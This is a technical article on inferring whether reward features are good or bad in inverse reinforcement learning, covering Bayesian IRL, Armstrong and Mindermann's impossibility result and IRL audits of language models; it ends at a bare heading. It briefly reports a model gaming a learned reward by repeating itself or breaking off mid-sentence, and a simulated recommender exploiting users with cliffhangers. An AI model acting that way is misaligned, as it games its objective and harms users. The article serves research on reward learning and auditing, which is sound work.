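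Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After they trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, its most likely route shared an average of 78.79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.38% for the fastest route.

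The experiment shows that maximum entropy IRL works at a large scale, but it provides less evidence about signs. Ziebart and colleagues treated everything the drivers traded off, such as time, stress and fuel, as a penalty that stops when the driver arrives. This assumption is sensible for taxi driving, so the interesting result was the relative size of the penalties. Mainly for speed, they also compared each demonstrated route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. Undirected behaviour then means picking a sensible route at random, which is a more demanding baseline than driving around Pittsburgh at random.

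The formula above needs an adjustment when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on what the agent does. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, drops this assumption by letting each choice depend only on what the agent could have known at the time. In 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer) called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

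### A probability for each sign

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights, with no measure of confidence in their signs. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version returns a probability distribution over rewards. It starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each reward before any evidence, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q is the highest total reward the agent can still achieve after taking that action, and β measures how reliably the expert chooses well.

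Three of the priors that they consider are symmetric about zero: a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax, a Gaussian, and a Laplacian, which puts more of its mass close to zero. Applied to the weight of a feature, each of these gives the two signs an equal chance at the start. After the demonstrations, the probability that the feature is bad is simply the share of the distribution that lies below zero. (A designer with real knowledge can use a lopsided prior instead, which is a step towards declaring the sign.)

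Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two options that differ only in one feature. The option with the feature is worth w and the other is worth nothing. With β = 1, the expert takes the option with the feature with probability p = exp(w)/(exp(w) + 1), so w = ln(p/(1 − p)). If he takes it 30% of the time, then w = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. The weight is negative, so he dislikes the feature even though he sometimes chooses it.

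This also shows how a learner that infers the signs can outperform the expert. Feature matching would take the bad option 30% of the time, as the expert does, lowering its reward by about 0.25 per choice. A learner that infers the negative sign and then optimizes never takes it. This improvement depends on assuming that the expert's bad choices were mistakes rather than evidence of what he wanted.

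In practice the learner sees a limited number of choices. In ten observations, this expert has about a 4.7% chance of choosing the option with the feature more than half the time and about a 10.3% chance of choosing it exactly half the time, so the majority of choices gives the correct sign only about 85% of the time. With thirty observations, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.6% and the chance of a tie to about 1.1%.

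The signs of weaker preferences are harder to infer. If the expert takes the option 45% of the time, so that w ≈ −0.20, ten observations give the wrong sign about 26% of the time. But a learner that then always takes the wrong option loses only 0.20 per choice, compared with 0.85 for the stronger preference. Multiplying the chance of an error by the resulting loss gives about 0.05 for the weaker preference and 0.04 for the stronger one. Most errors in inferring signs occur on features that matter little, which favours inferring them. But this comparison assumes equal numbers of observations, and drivers rarely demonstrate their preferences about the worst accidents.

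The next table shows what a Bayesian learner would conclude from ten choices. The prior is uniform over p from 0 to 1, which makes it symmetric about w = 0.

| Times the expert took the option with the feature | Best-fitting weight | Probability that the sign is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | −∞ | 99.95% |
| 3 of 10 | −0.85 | 88.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 of 10 | +0.41 | 27.4% |

After six choices out of ten, a learner that keeps only the best-fitting weight has the wrong sign and no indication that it might be wrong. The Bayesian learner also favors the wrong sign, but it still assigns the correct one a probability of more than a quarter. With 30 choices out of 100, the probability of a negative sign would be above 99.99%.

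More data would not help if the analyst had the wrong list of options. Suppose the expert was really choosing among four options, only one of which had the feature. An agent choosing at random would take that option 25% of the time, so an expert who takes it 30% of the time must like the feature a little (w ≈ +0.25). An analyst who assumed there were only two options would infer from the same 30% that the expert disliked the feature, because random choice would then give 50%.

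An uncertain sign affects the Bayesian learner differently from the worst-case learner, which plays Syed and Schapire's game. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward under the distribution. If the expert has split his choices evenly, the average weight is zero, so the Bayesian learner ignores the feature and improves the others, whereas the worst-case learner would match the expert on it exactly. If the sign is 89% likely to be negative, the Bayesian learner will normally avoid the feature altogether, at the risk of being wrong. This is much more useful than copying, though a designer who cannot tolerate a single disaster may not want a learner that takes that risk.

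Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One of the imperfect simulated experts had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method with a uniform prior recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir measured distance from the true reward, which is only an indirect measure of how many signs were right.

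### Worms that seek a temperature and worms that avoid it

A preference can change direction with experience, as it does in the nematode *C. elegans*. Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while worms raised at it without food avoid it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used IRL to infer what the worms were aiming for and how they reached it.

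They raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, and placed 80 to 150 of them at a time on plates whose temperature rose steadily from one side to the other. The plates covered 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C. Software tracked individual worms for an hour. The state was the temperature a worm felt and how fast that temperature was changing, since a worm cannot know where it is on the plate.

Their model gives each state a value v instead of using a weighted list of features. This value is the total reward that the worm can expect from there on, minus the effort of steering. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is proportional to p(s′|s)·exp(v(s′)), where p describes a worm that drifts, continuing in roughly the same direction. If every state had the same value, the model would predict only drifting. Drifting is therefore the baseline, as undirected behaviour is in maximum entropy IRL,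 and a state gets a high value when worms enter it more often than they would by drifting.

For fed worms, the inferred value was highest when the temperature was steady at 20°C, the temperature they grew up in. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it. Fed and starved worms of the same species, tested in the same apparatus, had opposite preferences, so a researcher who had assumed that worms like the temperature they grew up in would have been wrong about the starved ones. When Yamaguchi and colleagues destroyed a pair of heat-sensing neurons called AFD, the worms moved toward colder temperatures, and the inferred value rose steadily as the temperature fell.

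Biologists already knew about the contrast between fed and starved worms, so the study is better evidence that IRL can recover a known sign than that it can discover a new one. The new finding was that fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change to move toward 20°C, whereas starved worms used only the temperature to move away from 20°C. Temperature and its rate of change together predicted the movements of fed worms significantly better than temperature alone, and an analysis of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data indicated that the pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance.

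### Reading the objectives of language models

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce answers that score highly on a reward learned from people's preferences. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of that learned reward as a safety problem and suggests IRL as one way to examine it. An auditor who uses IRL to find out what a model has learned to seek or avoid needs to infer the signs, because assuming them would presuppose the answer.

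Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with an automatic toxicity classifier in place of human judges. They then looked for a reward, linear in the model's internal representation of a text, that scored the trained model's outputs above the original model's. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, although the figure in the abstract is only "up to 85%". When they used the smaller model's recovered reward to train a fresh model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, about the same as with the original reward.

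Joselowitz and colleagues argue that the signs of the learned weights show what a model promotes and what it suppresses. An auditor needs this information, but the experiment doesn't really test whether the signs provide it. The individual numbers in a model's internal representation have no obvious meaning, so a person can learn very little from a negative weight on one of them. The researchers also sorted the examples beforehand, pairing non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from the original. They therefore supplied the direction of the preference themselves, and the algorithm learned only how to recognize toxicity.

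Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) come closer to inferring the direction in *The Alignment Auditor*. They also compare a trained model with its original, but they treat an output as preferred because the trained model wrote it. If the training had made the model more toxic, the same procedure should have found a reward for toxicity. Because the baseline is now the model before training, the inferred reward describes what the training changed, not everything the model favours.

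Bou and colleagues use a Bayesian method with a Gaussian prior centred on zero for every weight. The posterior gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation, from which we can calculate the probability that it is negative. A mean of −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would make a negative sign about 98% likely. They mostly evaluate the reward as a whole rather than individual weights. The gap between the reward's scores for toxic and non-toxic text was 1.3 standard deviations for a model with one billion parameters and 1.8 for one with eight billion.

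They also showed why the uncertainty matters. They fed in the evidence in five rounds, and the distribution over rewards narrowed each time. When they trained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off in mid-sentence. Rewards from the later rounds didn't have this effect, and they reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward. A narrow distribution does not prove that the signs are right, because the distribution can also narrow under a false assumption as the data accumulate. Bou and colleagues could check the signs because they had chosen the original reward, but an auditor examining somebody else's model would have no known reward to compare against.

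The problem that the weights are hard to read may be easier to fix. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues use a language model to write the reward function as computer code, and improve it by trial and selection until it accounts for the expert's trajectories. A person can read the code and see whether it adds or subtracts points for a given event. *GRACE* reports accurate rewards on simulated robots, simple grid worlds and tasks on Android phones. The designer still has a say in the signs, but only by checking them after the method has inferred them from the demonstrations.

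A correctly inferred sign may also hold only in the setting where the analyst observed it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied this with choice tests instead of IRL. They confirmed that language models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes, then offered the models their preferred outcomes as a reward for good essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. They concluded that consistent choices are not evidence that the preferences work as incentives or affect what the models do elsewhere. An auditor who correctly inferred a positive sign from the choice tests could still have been wrong about how the model would behave on a real task.

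## The case that behaviour alone cannot settle the signs

The expert who chose a feature only 30% of the time seemed to dislike it, with a weight of about −0.85 if β = 1. But if β = −1, so that he tends to pick whichever option is worse for him, the weight is +0.85, and we could not tell the two cases apart however many more of his choices we observed. Methods that infer signs avoid this problem by assuming that the expert is at least roughly good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without this assumption, any reward is compatible with any behaviour.

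### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not help.

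They define the negative of a planner by

−p(R) = p(−R).

If p finds the policy with the most reward, −p finds the one with the least. When −p receives the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

An agent that maximises R acts exactly like an agent that minimises −R. For example, a recording of a driver who wants to hit cars and is good at it would look the same as a recording of a driver who wants to avoid them but always chooses the worst action for that goal.

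Opposite rewards are one case of a wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. They prove this in one step, by choosing the planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is.

The same gap appears in Bayesian IRL. The probability of a policy given a reward is

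P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Ramachandran and Amir in effect put all of that probability on planners that choose better actions more often.

Watching the agent in more environments does not help either if its planner is unknown. Moving a driver known to be rational from the walled road to one with a grass verge would show whether he minds leaving the road. But if we don't know the driver's planner and he keeps off the grass, he could be maximising a reward that penalises grass or minimising one that favours it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on every road, because planner −p with reward −R always produces the same policy as p with R.

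### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the evidence, a common remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. For any policy π, they describe several pairs that fit it and are nearly as simple as possible. The table shows these pairs, along with the opposite of the true pair, for a driver who has crashed.

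| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | He wanted to do everything he did |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Everything he did was the worst thing he could do |
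| −p | −R | He wants the opposite of what he really wants, and pursues it perversely |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate. A short program can build each of them from the policy, and any pair that fits the policy must contain the information needed to produce it. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

The opposite pair matters more for feature signs. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features usually rules out the rewards in the second and third rows, since those rewards have to single out a particular action in every state. It doesn't rule out −R, because reversing the sign of every weight gives another weighted sum of the same features. Adding two negations to a program for the true pair gives a program for the opposite pair, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

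Even if the two pairs are only about equally simple, a strict search for the shortest program may not find the true one. It should do so if the opposite pair is the true pair plus two minus signs, but the true pair could equally be the one written with the minus signs. A planner that minimises total reward takes no longer to program than one that maximises it, and a reward of +10 per collision is, if anything, shorter to write than one of −10. Which pair is shorter depends on notation. In physics such a tie would be harmless because both versions make the same predictions. Here both versions also predict the same driving, but a machine that maximises the inferred reward will avoid collisions under one and seek them under the other.

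Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the true pair could have the shortest possible description, the single character "0". They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and looking for a maximum are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This concession does little to weaken their argument about signs. To break the tie, a designer would have to pick a language in which negation takes a long description and the true pair happens to be the shorter one, which requires already knowing which pair is true.

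Their further claim, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. They argue that a true account of a person must specify how far each bias distorts each decision. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that the policy doesn't contain this information, since people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and one person may change his mind about it. However, a person's real planner and reward may still be the shortest description of his behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would favour the true pair.

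Reviewers criticised the same part of the argument. The machine learning conference NIPS (2018) published three reviews of a draft of the paper. One reviewer objected that the draft assumed the complexity of human biases without justification and relied on a constant that could be very large. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply. Another reviewer complained that a paper about human irrationality contained no evidence from human subjects. Neither objection affects the argument about opposite rewards, which only requires that negating a reward adds little complexity.

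### The cost of not knowing the sign

A learner that knows nothing about the planner might still look for a policy that is tolerable under every reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well any such policy can do, for agents that see a distorted version of their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to learning from an irrational agent, whose behaviour is a distorted guide to what he wants. (One of the NIPS reviewers thought that this part of their paper added little to the original.)

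The limit concerns regret, the value of the best policy minus the value of the learner's policy. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve under R, and let V be the value of the learner's policy. Its regret under R is M − V. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best achievable value is −m and the learner's regret is −m − (−V) = V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so at least one is half of M − m or more. For the reward with the widest range, M − m is the largest regret possible, so the learner's worst-case regret is at least half of that.

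In the earlier driving example, the careful policy was worth 6 and the ramming policy −95. If those are the highest and lowest possible values, a careful learner has no regret under the true reward and a regret of 101 under its opposite. The plan with the smallest worst-case regret is to toss a coin between careful driving and ramming, which gives an expected regret of 50.5 under either reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* contains a similar theorem, with an example in which an agent can do no better than alternate between two states and lose half of what it could have gained.

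No sensible designer would build the coin-tossing driver. The bound treats the opposite reward the same as the true one, which in practice means that a designer has to rule some rewards out. Copying the expert protects Syed and Schapire's learner when it doesn't know the signs, but it doesn't help here, because regret compares the learner with the best policy rather than with the expert.

### The overall sign and the relative signs

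Much less remains uncertain once the planner belongs to a known family. With a rationality parameter, the maximum entropy distribution over paths is

P(ζ) = exp(β w·f(ζ)) / Z.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality (2024)* uses the same formula with costs in place of rewards. Since β and w appear only as a product, demonstrations can at best determine u = βw. The implication for feature signs follows from the formula, but Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove it.

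In the earlier example with three ways of driving, the best weights were 0.13 on speed and −0.25 on collisions, with β = 1. With β = −1, weights of −0.13 and +0.25 fit equally well. Speed and collisions have opposite signs in both cases, so the demonstrations determine their signs relative to each other. In general, k features have 2^k possible patterns of signs. If the demonstrations determine every product u_i and none of them is zero, only two patterns remain, each the reverse of the other.

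Assuming β > 0 chooses between the two. So does declaring the sign of a single feature j, because

sign(w_i) = sign(u_i) × sign(u_j) × sign(w_j)

for every other feature i. A designer who declares that collisions are bad, and sees that the expert has fewer of them than the model predicts at u = 0, can infer that β is positive and hence that this expert likes speed. With ten features, one declaration replaces an assumption about the expert's rationality and leaves nine signs for the demonstrations to determine.

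The declared feature has to matter to the expert. If its weight is zero, so is u_j, and the declaration gives no information about β. It also helps if the feature strongly affects the expert's behaviour, because an error about the sign of u_j reverses all the other signs. With the uniform prior used earlier, if an expert has chosen a feature 3 times out of 10, the probability that its product is negative is 88.7%. A designer who relied on that feature alone would have about an 11% chance of getting all the other signs wrong. Declaring a second sign provides a check, because if the two declarations imply different signs for β, either one of them or the model is false.

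The assumption that β > 0 is fairly weak. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice (2020)* shows that the expected reward of a Boltzmann-rational agent increases with β. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, so a positive β means only that he does better than chance by his own standards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning (2022)* proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to certain harmless changes, but the proof assumes that β is known and positive.

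The symmetry also holds for some models of step-by-step choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey a model common to economics and IRL in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where σ is the size of the noise and Q includes what the agent expects to gain later. Reversing the signs of the reward, Q and σ together leaves all the model's equations true and every probability unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir's version is different, because their Q assumes perfect behaviour from the next step onwards. A negative β would then describe an agent who does badly now but expects to do well afterwards, and his behaviour might reveal this. That doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since an agent described by their −p seeks the worst outcome throughout.

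*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality (2015)* shows that a decision problem for a boundedly rational agent can take any non-zero β if the rewards change to match. A cautious agent can be redescribed as an equivalent "anti-rational" one that picks a harmful action, hoping the environment will save it.

### Errors that differ between features

One declared sign is enough only if the same β applies to every feature. Suppose the expert pursues each feature with a different degree of competence, so that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(Σ β_i w_i f_i). The demonstrations then determine only the products β_i w_i. Declaring the sign of w_j gives only the sign of β_j, so the other k − 1 features can have any combination of signs.

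For example, a driver might pursue speed competently and want to avoid collisions, but falsely believe that staying close to the car in front prevents them. As a result, he has more collisions than a driver who acted at random. Given that he likes speed, a learner will infer that his β is positive, and therefore that he likes collisions too. Because his mistake is systematic, more data will strengthen the inference to the wrong sign.

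Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, cite a study in which people clicked on links because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that treated those clicks as approval would make its pages harder to use. Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a video recommender whose users responded both to things they enjoyed and to tricks such as cliffhangers, which gave them nothing. When the recommender had information about both and chose videos only to get them watched, users finished about 77% of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. When it chose the videos users would most enjoy, they finished about 46% and had an average reward of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong built this gap into the model, so the results illustrate the problem but don't show how common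 it is.

Opposite rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the agent is neither perverse nor incompetent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be going by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational under either, given her estimate of Bob's cards. Her choices in other hands would probably reveal what she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that inferring this from her play already requires many assumptions about her.

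Estimating β from the data does not solve the problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards (2022)* reports that, in some settings with simulated short-sighted experts, the Boltzmann model fitted the experts' behaviour very well but failed to recover the reward, because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* proposes a different β for each human judgement, depending on how reliable that judgement is likely to be. This limits the damage from a bias by giving the affected judgements less weight. But to reverse a judgement that favours the worse option, someone would have to identify it and give it a negative β.

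### Learning the planner from data

If the planner is unknown, an obvious idea is to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner and twelve kinds of simulated expert in small grid worlds. Some were optimal and others had a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each kind came with and without random noise.

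Shah and colleagues assumed that an expert plans in the same way in similar environments. They note that this is not enough, because an expert who minimises −R in every environment still looks like one who maximises R. They therefore tried two further assumptions. The first method gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 tasks. The learner trained a planner network on those tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The known rewards serve the same purpose as declaring the sign. The second method gave the learner no rewards. The network was first trained to imitate an optimal agent, and the learner then adjusted the network and the rewards together. This near-optimal start serves the same purpose as assuming β > 0.

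The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by acting on the inferred reward. It also shows how often the learned planner and reward predicted the expert's moves after the grid's walls changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all experts | Reward earned, optimal expert | Moves predicted, optimal expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the expert is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
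| Assume the expert is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is the best experimental support for Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the near-optimal start, the learner predicted the optimal expert's moves better than any other method in the table, yet the reward it inferred was almost worthless. The 2.6% score was the same for all twelve experts, which suggests that the network learned to reproduce the behaviour without using the reward, much like the degenerate planner that ignores it. The learner did not infer the opposite reward, which would probably have produced a large negative score.

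Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, provided the learner had known rewards or a near-optimal start. But the network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the reward earned from the optimal expert rose to 98.1%, a gain of about 11 points over learning from known rewards. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from approximate planning. All the experts were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well either assumption would work for people.

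A bias that the designer already understands can even help in inferring rewards. *Human irrationality (2021)* gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

Later theory suggests that the model of the expert must be quite accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error about how the expert behaves, while the assumption of optimality is robust to none. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their results concern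 the reward as a whole, and a large error need not include a wrong sign. In a longer paper that year, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of such errors.

### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest set that would let a learner infer the rest.

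Gorman and Armstrong compare the task to semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives labels for a few examples and infers the rest. The normative assumptions serve as the labels. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this "is not a positive thing". That amounts to declaring the sign of a feature. Other assumptions are less like signs. The rule that moral values outweigh matters of taste, for example, concerns the relative size of weights.

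The number of such assumptions a designer needs depends on the expert's errors. If the errors are random and equally common for every feature, assuming one sign is enough. If each feature has its own bias, the designer may have to assume a sign for each and infer only the size of each feature's reward from the demonstrations. Gorman and Armstrong think that a complete list of assumptions for human values would be too complex to write by hand. They expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them.

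## The case for combining declared and inferred signs

A designer may be certain that collisions are bad, fairly sure that tailgating is bad, and have no opinion about changing lanes. Declaring all three signs would overstate what he knows, and inferring all three would ignore it. He can instead tell the learner how confident he is in each sign, let the demonstrations revise the ones he is less sure of, and look for other evidence where the demonstrations provide none.

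### A prior probability for the sign

Let q be the probability, before any demonstrations, that a feature's weight w is positive. The symmetric priors described earlier set q to 0.5, but Bayesian IRL works with any value. If D stands for the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

odds that w is positive = q/(1 − q) × P(D | w > 0)/P(D | w < 0).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The learner calculates it by averaging over the weight's possible sizes under each sign, so it still needs a prior over sizes.

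Suppose the designer is 90% sure that a feature is good, so q = 0.9 and the prior odds are 9 to 1. The demonstrations are 20 times as probable if the feature is bad as if it is good. The odds then fall to 9/20, or 0.45 to 1, and the probability that the feature is good falls to 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31. The learner now considers the feature more likely bad than good, but with less confidence than it would have had without the designer's opinion.

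| Prior probability that the sign is positive | After evidence of 20 to 1 for a negative sign | After a second batch with the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is a hard constraint, which no evidence can overturn. The row above it gives a similar result after one batch of evidence, but the second batch reverses the conclusion. A very confident designer therefore gives up little by writing 0.99 instead of 1, if the learner will see enough data to correct a mistake.

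The number of observed choices needed to outweigh a prior about a feature's sign depends on how strong the expert's preference is. If an expert takes the option with the feature 3 times out of 10, the odds from the data are about 7.8 to 1 that he dislikes the feature. With a prior probability of 0.9 that he likes it, the posterior probability that he likes it is 0.53. If he takes the option 30 times out of 100, the posterior falls below 0.001.

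These figures assume that the expert is better than random at getting what he wants. If the designer doubts that, demonstrations can change his beliefs only so far. Let q be 0.9 again, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the expert systematically pursues the opposite of his aims. Unlimited demonstrations establish that the expert avoids the feature. Either he dislikes it and is competent, with prior probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, or he likes it and is perverse, with prior probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The probability that he likes it is 0.009/0.108, or about 0.08, and more data of the same kind will never lower it. With a 10% chance of perversity, the limit is 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore remains with a soft prior, but it is milder because the designer can say how likely he thinks perversity is.

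### Advice about what to prefer and avoid

People can often say what they want more reliably than they can do it. A distracted driver makes mistakes at the wheel that he would never recommend to a pupil. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, built this into IRL by letting an adviser name some states or actions as preferred and others as avoidable. Each piece of advice becomes a constraint:

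U(preferred) − U(avoidable) ≥ ζ + δ.

U may be the immediate reward of a state, the expected total reward from that state onwards, or the expected total reward after an action. The algorithm maximizes ζ, which cannot be negative. The adviser sets δ, which controls how hard the constraint is. Separate parameters set the weight of the advice relative to the demonstrations. Advice that pits have a lower reward than other squares amounts to a negative sign on the feature "this square is a pit".

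In the first test of the method, the demonstrator moved at random around a 10-by-10 grid. IRL alone could only return a reward of zero everywhere. With nine pieces of advice, each to prefer moving north-east from one square on the diagonal, the method found a reasonable reward. Kunapuli and colleagues then tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to cross a 5-by-5 grid with four pits, and without advice it reached the goal at most half the time. Two pieces of advice about which states were better brought it close to optimal behaviour. Advice also improved performance in traffic control, sailing and highway driving.

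It helped particularly in states the demonstrator never entered. A good driver avoids the most dangerous situations and so gives no examples of what to do in them, but an adviser can name them in a sentence.

Kunapuli and colleagues also corrupted the advice, leaving out or altering 10% of the states in it while keeping the demonstrations optimal. The learner coped fairly well with missing advice because it could recover some of the information from the demonstrations. Wrong advice did more harm. Their settings may explain part of the difference. They call a constraint with δ = 0 soft, and they used that value in all four tasks. But since ζ cannot be negative, demonstrations can shrink the gap between the preferred and avoidable states to zero but cannot reverse it. A negative δ would allow a reversal of limited size, and would be closer to a prior of 0.9 than to one of 1.

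### Showing the robot a feature

An adviser needs words for the feature, and the robot needs a representation of what those words refer to. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the person teaches the robot a feature by demonstrating it. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm directly above the laptop and then leads it away. This records a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the feature's value only decreases. A trace of 10 states contains 45 ordered pairs, and the robot trains a neural network to give the earlier state in each pair the higher value, so the person never has to assign numerical values.

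A trace alone shows the robot in which direction a feature increases, but not whether more of it is good. A person who wanted the arm close to the laptop could give the same trace as someone who wanted it far away. The robot learns the weight afterwards, from demonstrations of the task or from people pushing the arm as it works. The trace does give the person and the robot the same encoding of the feature, which prevents wrong signs caused by the two disagreeing about what a higher value means. If the instructions also say that every trace must begin in the worst place, the person declares the sign as well by giving the trace.

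Bobu and colleagues' physical robot arm learned features that closely resembled the intended ones. Non-expert users could also teach usable features, though the pandemic confined that study to an online simulation. Rewards built on the taught features mostly generalised better than rewards learned directly from raw states, but the advantage was less clear when novices had taught every feature.

Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from a cup beside the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects instead. If the person slides the laptop away until the motion is acceptable, the improvement can only be due to the laptop.

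They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup next to it that it could ignore. Every model they tried treated the area around both objects as costly when it learned from movements of the arm. When learning from edits to the scene, a model that represents each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the true cost. Two other models had more freedom to combine objects, and they marked too wide an area as costly. Bobu and colleagues' original method could not connect the cost to the laptop at all. In another test, the laptop mattered only when the robot carried an open cup. The person could also give "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. These traces let the person declare a weight of zero, which a choice between plus and minus does not allow.

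In these experiments, higher feature values meant higher cost, so the sign was fixed by convention and the traces determined only what it applied to. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and left recovering the weights and running user studies to future work. The results show that scene edits carry information that arm movements lack, but not that an untrained person would provide it.

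### Choosing what to ask

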